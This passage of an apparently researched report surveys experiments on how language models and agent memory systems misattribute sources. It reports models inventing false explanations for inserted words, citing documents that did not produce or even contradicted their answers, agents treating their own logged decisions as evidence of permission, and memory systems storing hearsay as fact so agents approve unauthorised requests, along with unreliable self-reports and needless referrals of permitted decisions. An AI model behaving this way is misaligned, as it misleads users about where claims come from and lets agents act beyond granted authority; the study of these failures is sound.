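In the first experiment, each model judged the source of a pair either in the same reply that completed it or two turns later. All six models identified their own words every time. This is limited evidence that they can tell sources apart, because the prompt with the blank was still in the context window. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "internal", and a model that always gave that answer would score 100% on its own words.

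Results for supplied words varied much more. Llama 3.3 was right about 94% of them when it did the whole task in one reply and 100% when the task was spread over several turns. The smaller standard Gemma model was right about only 48% in the multi-turn version.

Some of these errors began before the model judged the source. When the same Gemma model had to do everything in one reply, it failed to copy the supplied word in 63% of trials and wrote a different one. If it then called that word its own, the experimenters counted a source error, even though the model was right. Spreading the task over several turns cut the copying failures to 10%, but the model still made real source-monitoring errors, judging the source correctly for only 53.5% of the words it had copied properly.

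#### After a delay

The second experiment was closer to a human memory test. The model first completed 10 or 20 pairs, then answered questions about their sources. Each question showed the first word of a pair and asked where the second had come from. Ranjan and colleagues ran every model 200 times in each condition, which gave 72,000 judgements. In half of the conditions, they told the model after each answer whether it was right.

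| Condition | Right about its own words | Right about supplied words | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| Feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% | 56.6% |
| Both together | 47.6% | 66.4% | 57.0% |

Guessing would give an average of 50%. The models scored higher on supplied words mostly because they tended to answer "external". Without feedback, they gave that answer for 76% of the supplied words and 62% of their own. One of the Gemma models called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs.

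Most models performed close to chance once the analysis allowed for this lean. The exception was Llama 3.3, which, with ten pairs and no feedback, separated the two sources as well as an unbiased judge who is right about 84% of the time. It did somewhat worse with 20 pairs. Total size does not explain the difference, because Llama 4 is larger than Llama 3.3 but did no better than the small models on several measures.

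Feedback removed the models' average lean towards answering "external", but it didn't make them better overall at telling the sources apart. Its effects varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 improved slightly with the shorter list, while the smaller standard Gemma model began calling its own words external and supplied words internal more often than chance would predict. Each feedback message named the correct source of the previous word and came with the next question, so a weak model may have confused the two. Feedback also made the models copy supplied words less reliably.

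The models' stated confidence was not a reliable guide to their mistakes. In the first experiment they were more confident when they were right, but after the delay, average confidence on right and wrong answers differed by 0.001 points on the six-point scale. Stated confidence depended mainly on which model was answering. With feedback and the shorter list, Llama 3.3 tended to be more confident when it was wrong, even though its accuracy had improved. The mistakes are false accounts of a source with no usable warning, so they meet this report's definition of confabulation.

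The delay results are harder to interpret because the team ran the models through a program called Ollama and left its context length at the default setting. Ollama's *Context length* gives a default of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on graphics cards with little memory and up to 256,000 on those with a lot. If a conversation exceeded the limit, the earliest pairs may have dropped out of the context window, and the model would have had to guess about them. This is most likely in the long conversations with feedback. The short ones without feedback probably fit, and most models did badly in those too.

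#### Newer models

By late 2026, all six models were old and much stronger ones were in use. The closest tests on newer models concern a related ability. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some frontier models can tell their own earlier messages from inserted ones better than chance, though unreliably and partly from style and formatting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models usually deny that a word is theirs when an experimenter has put it into their answer. The researchers could make a model more likely to accept the word as its own by first adding a representation of it to the model's internal activity. This suggests that the model judges at least partly from traces of what it was about to say.

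Judging by these results, a frontier model would probably do better on the word pairs than the small Gemma models did, but we can't tell how much better. The results also don't cover memory for documents, which matters more for a RAG system.

#### Taking a foreign word for one's own

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) tested the opposite mistake, in which a model treats someone else's word as its own. While a model answered a simple factual question, a program replaced every "the" in its output with an unrelated word such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli ran 19 open models with about 2 to 72 billion parameters through 10,100 trials each.

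In most trials the answer became incoherent or fixated on the odd word. The share of replies that commented on the word ranged from 1% to 46% depending on the model, but fewer than one in a thousand stated that a word had been substituted. Replies that commented on the word usually gave an innocent but false explanation. Examples from three models were a claim to have been trying to be playful, an apology for a slip the model had not made, and a claim that the user's question contained a typing error.

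Text in that position is normally the model's own, so the models had little reason to treat the experimenter's word as foreign. They could still have answered "I don't know why that word is there", but they made up a history for it instead. All 19 models became measurably less certain of the next few words after a substitution, which shows that it affected their internal processing, but in most replies it led to confusion rather than a warning.

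### Correct citations and faithful ones

RAG systems usually state their sources through citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties that a good citation should have. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally influenced the statement.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document that says so. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document. If the model would have written "Berlin" anyway and then attached a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The two answers look identical to the user. A model that only looks for a match might also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife,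 which would make the citation incorrect as well as unfaithful.

A citation is correct but unfaithful when the source supports the answer but the system didn't get the answer from it. Such a citation is accurate if it is only meant as a place to check the answer, which may be enough for a lawyer who just needs an authority for a point of law. It is false as an account of where the answer came from, even though the answer is true. This matters when a user treats the citation as evidence that the system has read and relied on the file.

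#### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They gave it search engine users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and collected its cited answers. Then they took a short phrase from an answer, usually two to four tokens long, added it to a different document, and asked the question again. A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text doesn't support the answer, so a model that chooses citations by meaning should ignore it.

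Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random. It did so in 57% of cases when it had judged the document relevant but had not cited it before, and in 55% when it had already cited the document for something else.

These figures have no baseline. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added one when they repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four sets of questions. The model had to end every sentence with one citation. The researchers took four consecutive words from one of its sentences, inserted them into another passage, and counted how often the sentence's citation moved to that passage. For the baseline, they established how often the model would have cited the passage without the inserted words.

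For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the baseline was zero, so the planted words caused every change in citation. The citation changed for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of the sentences in the three sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in the set based on web pages. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article was still available.

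Some of the passages tested were ones that the model had already cited for another sentence. In the baseline, without the planted words, it cited these passages somewhere in the answer 100% of the time, because the researchers had chosen passages that it cited. With the planted words, it cited them 79% to 90% of the time. A raw count of this kind does not measure post-rationalisation, so the 55% from the earlier study needs caution. The other rates are not directly comparable either, since the two studies used different models and ways of counting.

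The test has limits. The planted fragment names the actor, so the altered cartoon summary contains part of the claim. The one-citation rule also stopped the model from citing both passages. A change in citation shows that the model chose its source by surface wording, but it does not show that the answer came from the model's weights. The model may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then cited the wrong text. The citation is just as misleading in either case to a user who follows the link.

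Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two of them misplaced citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The experiment could have missed changes smaller than about seven percentage points, but it rules out a large improvement. Training a model to find the right answer therefore does not seem to teach it to credit the right document.

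*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model to another, to find which components change the citation. In the eight-billion-parameter model tested, shallow cues drove the choice of citation, in a process that ran in parallel with the one producing the answer and was largely separate from it. If larger models work the same way, a good answer is weak evidence of a good citation.

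### When a document contradicts the weights

To show that an answer came from parametric knowledge, researchers have to change the documents so that they contradict it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, but if it repeated the original, it must have drawn on its weights, because the original number was no longer in the text.

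The replacement has to be thorough. In an early version of the test the team changed the passages but not their titles, so a text headed "2016 Summer Olympics" said 2029 in the body. A model that answered 2016 might simply have read the title. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates, which now stand as follows for 800 questions:

| Model | Parameters | Claims that came from the weights | Share of those claims with a citation |
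|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% |

The last column matters most for the support claim. The four larger models cited a passage for nearly every claim they took from their weights, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. The claims from their weights were true, but the models attributed them to documents that contained different information and gave the user links to those documents. Every one of these citations was wrong, because no passage still contained the year.

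The rates depended on how implausible the false year was. The 7-billion model stuck to its own year in 4.6% of cases when the false year was two to five years off, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Abbas and colleagues discarded between 19% and 24% of the cases because the answer did not clearly give one year or the other.

The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, probably because larger models have memorised more. The 7-billion-parameter model could give the right year without documents for 220 of the claims. When the passages disagreed, it answered from its weights for 13.2% of those claims, compared with 2.9% of the claims where it could not give the right year unaided. It still followed the altered passages for 191 of the 220, so knowing a fact does not usually stop a model from accepting a document's version.

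In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model gave the year in the passage, added the year it had learned, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. The other models almost never did this, though it alerts users to a conflict they can investigate. Larger models may therefore answer from their weights more often but also report more of the conflicts, and it isn't clear which effect is stronger in models with far more than 14 billion parameters.

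Abbas and colleagues then tried the standard automatic check, in which a separate model decides whether the passages support each claim. It could not distinguish claims taken from the answering model's weights from claims taken from the passages. They say this is unavoidable because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is a good argument about ordinary retrieval, where the documents and the weights usually agree, but it does not explain this result. The cited passage contradicted the claim in every case, and a competent checker should have noticed. The failure is stronger evidence of a weakness in the small checking models than of a problem with checking in general.

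#### Which source wins

Abbas and colleagues' experiment is part of a larger body of work on knowledge conflicts. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a model is told that the capital of France is London and then asked what the capital is. It also cites a 2021 study in which models often kept to the facts they had memorised. Researchers usually select questions that the model answers correctly without help, as *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) does, and then place an altered passage before each one, so the tests concern facts the model already knows.

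According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on their weights for well-known facts and on the supplied text when they are less certain. For the firm with two suppliers, there is little risk that a model will answer from its weights instead of the letter, because no model learned from public text what supplier B charged on 5 March. The risk is greater for a legal or medical system, where the model was trained on a great deal of text about the subject.

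*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes tests in which supplied text was least likely to change a model's answer when the fact was disputed or varied over time. Whether a fact was changeable predicted this better than its popularity did. This is a particular problem because developers often add retrieval to keep such facts up to date.

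Supplied documents can also interfere with a model's use of its own knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) compared tasks that required the supplied text, tasks that required the model's own knowledge, and tasks that required little knowledge of any kind. A conflict between the text and the model's knowledge lowered performance on all the tasks that needed knowledge, including those in which the model should have ignored the documents and answered from its weights. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines a similar problem in models that grade other models' answers, where the reference answer may contradict what the grading model learned. A developer who uses a language model to check another model's sources can't assume that the checker will keep the supplied text separate from its own knowledge.

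A model makes a source error when it gives its own version of a claim instead of the document's, but still credits the document. A model that repeats a false claim from a document and cites the document accurately, as in the misprinted price example, is not confabulating.

### Asking the model where the answer came from

In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) asked four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters whether their answers came from a document or from their own knowledge. The researchers first gave each model a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. The document gave the right answer, gave a wrong one, or was about something else.

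The models did well in this simple setting. Both the answer and the report were as expected in 92% to 100% of cases, with one exception caused mainly by refusals to answer. But the scoring was lenient, because a model that read "The capital of France is Paris" and answered "Paris" was expected to name the document, even though it could have known the answer already. The reports may therefore show only that a relevant document was present, not that the model used it.

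The team also investigated how the models produced these reports. A model stores attention keys and values for each piece of text it reads or writes, so that later words can use them. The researchers edited these keys and values after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. Removing the document, or replacing it with another, never changed the report in any of the four models. The models could read the replacement, since they could quote it when asked.

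They then kept the document and the wording of the conversation the same, but replaced the stored numbers for the question and answer with those from a run with a different kind of document. The model's report of its source then always matched the other run. A model that still had a supporting document reported answering from its own knowledge, and the reverse also happened.

So the models identified the source from traces left over from producing the answer, rather than by comparing the answer with the document again. People do something similar when they judge a memory by what it contains. Such traces can be accurate, and in these short conversations they usually were. But a model's report of its source is not a fresh check of the document, even when the document is still available. Afendulev and colleagues used one wording of the source question and mostly very short documents, so their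 results don't show how reliable these reports would be in a real search product.

### Mixing several documents

None of the experiments above measured exactly the kind of mistake in "Anna met David on Tuesday," a false answer that combined two true records. Khan and Bhuyan come closest on attribution, because their model kept the right content but credited the wrong one of five passages. For 37% of the questions in one of their sets, all five passages came from the same article, so a misplaced citation would still lead the reader to roughly the right place. Citations also moved in the other three sets, which had no such questions.

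Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, used a larger collection of documents and a task that resembles a reporter's work. They asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's document tool NotebookLM about 300 documents on TikTok litigation and policy in the United States. They varied how specific the questions were and how many documents the tools received, then examined the answers sentence by sentence.

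Thirty per cent of the answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was about 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Few errors involved invented names or numbers. More often, the tools described a source in ways the documents did not support, or turned an attributed opinion into a general statement. For example, if a company's lawyer argues that a law is unconstitutional and the answer says that the law is unconstitutional, the answer repeats a claim from the archive but omits who made it. The agent's note that left out the supplier's name omitted its source in the same way.

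The 30% can't serve as a rate of source misattribution because it covers several kinds of error and these products have since changed. The errors do show that an answer can be wrong even when it contains no invented person, date or document, and a check for invented names would miss most of them.

### How far the likeness to patients goes

Several of these results resemble those of confabulating patients. In tests with two possible answers, Turner's three patients correctly identified which sequence a picture had come from only 53% of the time, and the six models in Ranjan and colleagues' delay test averaged 57%. The patients often said they had heard words they had only imagined, and the models without feedback called most of their own words external. But healthy people also make this mistake, though less often, and the models tended to answer "external" in general. The direction of the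 error is therefore not evidence that models share the patients' impairment.

Both the patients and the models did better when they had less to keep track of. The patients improved greatly on a short version of the heard-or-imagined test, and the models never misjudged their own words when there was only one pair to consider. However, the models had an advantage over the patients because the blank was still in the text.

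*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases in which four open models gave an outdated fact, such as the former holder of an office, even though other prompts showed they had learned the newer one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt brought out the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases. The mother who set out to feed her grown-up son made a similar error, because her memory of him as a small boy was real but belonged to another time. The models' error was much easier to remedy, since correcting the mother only upset her.

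The models' explanations in Cetoli's experiment resemble HW's. He claimed to have been married for four months, and explained his children's adult ages by saying he had adopted them. In both cases, the speaker gave a false explanation for an anomaly they had not deliberately created. But HW was defending his own error, while the models were explaining a word someone else had inserted.

Language models differ most clearly from patients in that a full record of their past can remain available. A patient cannot replay a past day to check whether a conversation took place. In Ranjan and colleagues' delay test, the earlier turns were still in the context window unless the software had cut them off, and anyone with a copy of the transcript could have scored 100%. The "delay" only added more text, so nothing had faded. Llama 3.3 made considerable use of this record, but the other models scored poorly,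 so having the record is not enough. Unlike clinicians, developers can also work around the problem by having a program look up the turn in which a word first appeared.

Parametric knowledge, which is stored in the model's weights, has no such record. Neither the model nor its developers can usually trace a fact back to the page it was learned from, so here the model is closer to the patient's position. Unlike the patient, who once had the experience at a particular place and time, the model may never have stored where the fact came from.

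The mother held to her story for months, whereas a model's mistake about who said what disappears when the conversation ends, unless the system has saved it in a memory store.

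## Controlled tests of memories that agents write for themselves

If an agent saves a mistake about who said what, it can read the mistake months later as a record of what happened. Most memory products reword conversations before storing them, which makes such mistakes possible because the rewording can drop the speaker's name or any doubts the speaker expressed.

### One remark in six steps

Suppose an assistant's memory store contains a note that a report is due on the 13th, and a user then tells the assistant, "My colleague thinks the deadline moved to the 20th."

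| Step | What the system has afterwards | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | The whole message, with the speaker and the time | Nothing |
| Extraction | "Colleague thinks the deadline moved to the 20th" | The rest of the conversation |
| Rewriting | "The deadline moved to the 20th" | The colleague and the doubt |
| Updating | The new note, in place of the one about the 13th | The earlier date |
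| Retrieval | The new note, as the best match for "When is the report due?" | Nothing more |
| Use | The answer "You told me the deadline moved to the 20th" | Nothing more |

The user never told the assistant that the deadline had moved, only what a colleague thought. The answer therefore gives the wrong source, even if the report really is due on the 20th.

The store lost detail during rewriting, but the assistant could still have avoided a false account by replying, "I have a note of a new date, but I don't know where it came from." Instead, it misattributed the source by crediting the user. If it had also said that the client had agreed to the extension, it would have invented a detail, because nobody had said that.

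The studies below don't sort errors this way, and they use "confabulation" in different senses. *Honest Lying* applies it to stored lessons, and *Conversational Hallucination Drift* applies it to wrong answers. Others use "hallucination" and include omissions. To compare the results, it helps to ask of each error whether the content was ever there and whether the system gave it the wrong source.

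### Errors at extraction, updating and answering

Most tests of memory systems check only the final answer, which does not show where an error began. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored extraction, updating and answering separately. They used a language model to create 20 fictional users and about 30,000 turns of their conversations with an assistant. They marked 14,948 items that a memory system should store and wrote 3,467 questions. Human annotators checked 700 of the sessions and rated 95.7% of the material correct.

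The measure closest to source monitoring tests whether a system stores false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. The conversations contain 2,648 such details. In one example, the assistant says it remembers that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive, and the user replies by mentioning Linda and Joseph. A system that then stores Mark as a supportive friend has treated the assistant's words as information from the user.

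These are the results for five commercial or open-source memory systems:

| System | True items stored | Assistant's false details stored | Updates made correctly | Updates missed | Questions answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 19.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 30.0% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 15.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 22.2% |
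| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3% | 52.3% | 21.9% |

Three of the four systems with extraction scores stored the assistant's false details at least as often as the true items. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because a true item counted only if the system extracted it correctly. Still, the scores give little sign that these three systems distinguished the user's statements from the assistant's. MemOS did better but stored more than half of the false details.

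A low rate of false memories can also be misleading. In a longer version of the test, Chen and colleagues added unrelated conversation until each user had about a million tokens. Mem0 then stored only 12% of the false details, but also only 3% of the true items.

Errors in updating were mostly omissions. The systems made a wrong change in about 1% of cases or fewer, but missed 37% to 94% of the changes they should have made. A missed update loses detail, which can lead to a mistake about time. If the store still has a user's old job title and the agent gives it as the current one, the agent is treating something that was once true as still true, like the mother who went to feed her grown-up son.

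Between 15% and 30% of the final answers were wrong, and the systems left another 18% to 35% of the questions unanswered. They did comparatively well on questions about details that nobody had mentioned, which gives some support to Mohamed's argument that a memory system can detect a gap in what it has stored. They did worse on questions about things that had changed, where the store often contained an outdated answer.

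Several of the benchmark's designers also helped develop MemOS, the system that did best overall. A later system, *TRUSTMEM* (2026), adds a verifier that checks whether each update keeps valid old memories and avoids unsupported changes. On the shorter test, TRUSTMEM stored 56.7% of the true items and missed 48.6% of the updates, which is better than Mem0's results but worse than the published figures for MemOS.

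HaluMem doesn't score retrieval separately, but source errors can start there too. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case in which a memory system called Theoria had to name the three stages at which HaluMem tests for errors. Theoria answered correctly when it could retrieve a small or medium amount of text. When it could retrieve more, it also retrieved a paper about another system, EverMemOS, and gave that system's memory stages as HaluMem's.

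All of HaluMem's conversations have a single user, so it cannot test whether a system would mix up two coworkers. Yang, Lai and colleagues point out in *GroupMemBench* that most memory systems and tests assume one user, although people already use agents in group conversations.

### Hearsay stored as fact

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested the rewriting step that removed the colleague from the deadline note. In the main scenario, someone remarks that a person has been given a role, and an agent later uses its memory to decide whether to grant that person's requests. The person doesn't have the role, so the agent should refuse some of the requests. Kwon compared Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, with a control that stored every message verbatim.

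Both products turned all five wordings of the casual remark into a flat, dated statement, while the control kept the original wording every time. Changing the model that did the rewriting made little difference. Four models each produced a flat statement in at least four of five cases, which suggests that the usual method of extracting "facts" is responsible.

Kwon then bypassed the store and put different versions of the false claim directly into the context windows of five models. When the claim was a flat assertion, all five approved every request that it would have justified. Attributing the claim to a user or an official record made no difference to four of them. When "probably" was added, the two Claude models approved nothing, and the other three approved between 24% and 40% of all requests, down from 81%. "Reportedly" had much less effect, and four of the five models treated it exactly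 like a flat assertion.

The source also made no difference in a second task, where the claim overstated a project's remaining budget. Each model wrongly approved 38% of the expenses whether the figure had no source, came from a user or came from an official record.

The error begins when the stored memory leaves out who said something and any doubt about it. It becomes source misattribution when the agent treats a passing remark as an established fact, even though none of the content is invented. The results also show that a source label in the store may not help if the model ignores it.

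Models handled the word "reportedly" differently. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 never discussed it when explaining their approvals, and some of their explanations dropped it. Both gave a false account of what their memory supported. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted in 18 of 19 approvals that nobody had verified the claim, but approved the request anyway. Its account was mostly accurate, so its mistake is better described as a bad decision than as confabulation. The newer GPT-5.4 accepted hearsay only about 5% of the time, so stronger models may handle it better.

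The same failure can occur even when the original remark was true. In another test, the person had once held the role but had since lost it. When someone mentioned the change in the same conversation, both products corrected their notes and the agent made no wrong approvals. When the change happened elsewhere, the old note remained, and the agent approved 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

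Kwon built these scenarios by hand, and the last test had only four conversations per condition. The scenarios show that the failure can happen and what triggers it, but not how often it happens in real use.

### Agents that trust their own diagnoses

A memory store can also contain statements that came only from the agent. *Honest Lying* examines one such kind, the explanations that an agent writes for itself after each failed attempt at a task. The data came from old logs of GPT-3.5 doing household tasks, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a coffee machine, in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld.

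The agent failed at least once on 50 tasks. It got stuck on 16 of them, meaning that at least half of its later explanations for each task nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 explanations it wrote for these 16 tasks named the right object. In the mug task, all 14 explanations were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulator gave the agent the correct task at the start of every attempt.

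*Honest Lying* describes the problem as failed reality monitoring, which fits how the agent kept relying on its own explanations. The tomato's origin is less clear. The first explanation was a source misattribution if the tomato came from another task, but an invention if the model made it up. The source was clearer in a second case, where the agent kept following a search route based on the layout of a previous room.

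The paper also tested whether wrong explanations caused the failures. The agent attempted each of the 16 tasks up to ten times, with its memory erased before every attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with memory now took one each. The agent failed the other 14 even without memory, so bad explanations cannot be the only reason it struggled with them. The effect on those 14 is uncertain, because the paper reports an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the stuck tasks but elsewhere counts none of them as solved.

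The slightly newer GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time but still solved only two of the 16 tasks. The result of 0 out of 121 is therefore specific to an old model. GPT-4o-mini's results also show that an agent can remember its task correctly and still be unable to do it.

In ALFWorld, the agent learned only that it had failed and had to guess why. When a program instead listed the actions that had no effect, 86% of the explanations named the right object, and the agent solved three tasks. Some of these false diagnoses therefore seem to come from the agent filling gaps in its information, as the developers' argument would predict. But the agent lacked the cause of a failure, and no archive of earlier conversations would have contained that information.

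Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, found a clearer failure of reality monitoring. They tested whether agents keep accurate records of who has permission to do what. In one experiment, they added a line to the history after each request, recording the agent's decision, and a model then updated the memory. Over three rounds, the models created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own lines. In a control with neutral messages, they created four.

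The agent had thus treated its record of its own decision as evidence that somebody had given permission. The main harm was to legitimate work, since the share of permitted requests that the agent carried out was 14.3 percentage points lower than in the control. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

### Guesses about users

Personal assistants have a similar problem when they build profiles of their users. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured it with a test called MirageBench. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and asked for six pieces of writing, including a dating profile, a gift recommendation and a description of the person's apartment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged whether the facts supported each of 143,616 claims. On a sample of 400 claims, it agreed with a human annotator 95% of the time about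 which ones went beyond the facts.

On average, 41.6% of a model's claims (range 35% to 49%) went beyond what the facts supported. About three-quarters of these claims had no basis in the facts, so most of the errors were inventions rather than source misattributions. The other quarter relied on stereotypes, such as the idea that a software engineer lives in a minimalist apartment.

They are also not all confabulations. Anyone asked to describe a stranger's apartment from three facts about their job and hobbies would have to make something up. The models went beyond the evidence in 57.8% of their claims about apartments but only 27.0% of those about gifts. They were much more careful when Sun and colleagues asked them directly what they could infer about a person and what evidence they had, and the judge rejected less than 5% of those inferences.

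The guess becomes a source error if the assistant saves it and later presents it as something the user said. A small pilot study suggests how this could happen. Over eight rounds of conversation with two fictional users, GPT-5.5's memory grew to an average of 125 inferred attributes. None of the 12 models withdrew an inference in response to a later message that contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for a user who later described visiting a big city for the first time for fun. But the models were instructed to keep earlier attributes, so the growth is partly a result of the study's design.

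Asking models to check their own claims was of limited help. Qwen3-8B flagged 13.0% of its claims as going too far, while the independent judge flagged 48.7%. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58.2% of its own claims, compared with the judge's 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer problems tended to have more of them (correlation −0.60), though the estimate is uncertain with so few models (95% confidence interval −0.90 to +0.06). The correlation is still enough to show that a model's report on itself is a poor basis for choosing it.

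Self-checks were more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When one answer had many unsupported claims and another had few, the model's own check ranked them correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Stated confidence was less useful in Ranjan and colleagues' models, where it was almost the same for right and wrong answers after a delay.

Reviewing finished memories is harder still. Cerruti and colleagues had models write eight versions of the same memory, and in 54.2% of cases at least one version was exactly right. When the models reviewed all eight, they chose an exact version in only 23.8% of cases. Using a different model as the reviewer raised this to 25.0%.

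### Lessons rewritten many times

Agents also store lessons from tasks they have completed and revise them as they gain experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from examples of coloured grids. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They then gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but the results show that it is the share it solved.)

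Some of this drop could be chance, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had just solved. In a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten runs, the model averaged 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of rewriting. This drop is smaller but more reliable. Repeated rewriting also mattered more than the content. When the model wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

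Newer agents that managed their own memories followed a similar course over 400 steps:

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then got worse, although Claude Sonnet 5 still ended with a higher score than it had without memory. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but nothing in the table suggests that greater ability alone solves the problem.

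Zhang and colleagues found that the models often combined different types of puzzle in one lesson, or left out the conditions for applying it. In an online shopping task, one stored procedure led the agent to keep clicking "Next" when it should have clicked "Buy Now". Removing that procedure improved the agent's results.

This is mainly loss of detail, because a lesson that was correct for one type of problem no longer includes the words that limited it to that type. Combining puzzles is closer to source misattribution, because the agent applies experience from one kind of task as though it came from another. But the scores measure only whether the agent solved the puzzle, so a lower score doesn't show how often the agent gave a false account of its past.

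### Whether better record-keeping solves the problem

Developers can reply that these are record-keeping failures, which a store with complete records and reliable source labels would prevent. The same studies tested several ways of improving the records.

#### Keeping the original records

In one series of puzzle tests, Zhang and colleagues compared different restrictions on rewriting. GPT-5.4 solved 43.2% of the puzzles when it could freely edit its old lessons, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, and 70.0% when it also couldn't see the old ones while writing. With the original records and no rewritten lessons, it solved 76.6%.

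In a test with everyday phone and computer apps, two of four models did best with rewritten lessons rather than original records. Zhang and colleagues also accept that an agent cannot add complete records to its context window indefinitely, so it will eventually have to summarise them or select from them.

Keeping the original words also doesn't ensure that a model will take them into account. In Kwon's tests, the verbatim store preserved the casual remark exactly, but four of the five models approved as many requests as they had with the rewritten notes. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, treated the claim as tentative and referred the doubtful requests to a person. A program that prints a record unchanged avoids this problem, but an agent that acts on its memory has to interpret the record.

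#### Labels and cautious wording

With Mem0, adding an "unverified" label to the rewritten notes reduced wrong approvals from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. But when the memory was correct, the label led one model to refer 74% of decisions to a person, although the model had enough information to decide all of them. An explicit instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but every model then referred every decision, even when the memory was correct.

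Telling the rewriting model to preserve the speaker's uncertainty worked better. Wrong approvals based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, while referrals to a person rose from 35% to 70%. Statements that the speaker had made with authority kept their confident wording, and the agent continued to act on them. However, the rewriting model still dropped some doubts, and a speaker can be confident but wrong.

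#### Scoring reliability

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *MMA*, gave each retrieved memory a reliability score, a weighted sum of three parts. The first is a fixed rating for the memory's source. The second halves after each set period, so with a half-life of 30 days, a 60-day-old memory scores 0.25 on this part. The third measures how well the memory agrees with the other retrieved memories.

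The gains on standard tests were small. Accuracy at checking facts was 59.93%, compared with 59.87% for the system without scores. In a test of long conversations, a version that used only source and age reduced wrong answers from 317 to 298.

On a test of conflicts between a reliable and an unreliable speaker, scoring helped in some cases and hurt in others. When a picture supported the usually unreliable speaker, the system with scores was right 41.2% of the time, while the original system was never right. But when the picture was too vague to settle the question and the correct response was to say so, scoring lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 40.0%. The original system's high accuracy was partly accidental, because it often said it didn't know after failing to find the evidence. The system with scores found more evidence but drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

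Another weakness of the agreement score is that it compares embeddings, so "the deadline moved" and "the deadline did not move" could count as support for each other. Several copies of the same rumour would also raise each other's scores, even though they all came from one colleague.

#### Requiring permissions to trace to a valid event

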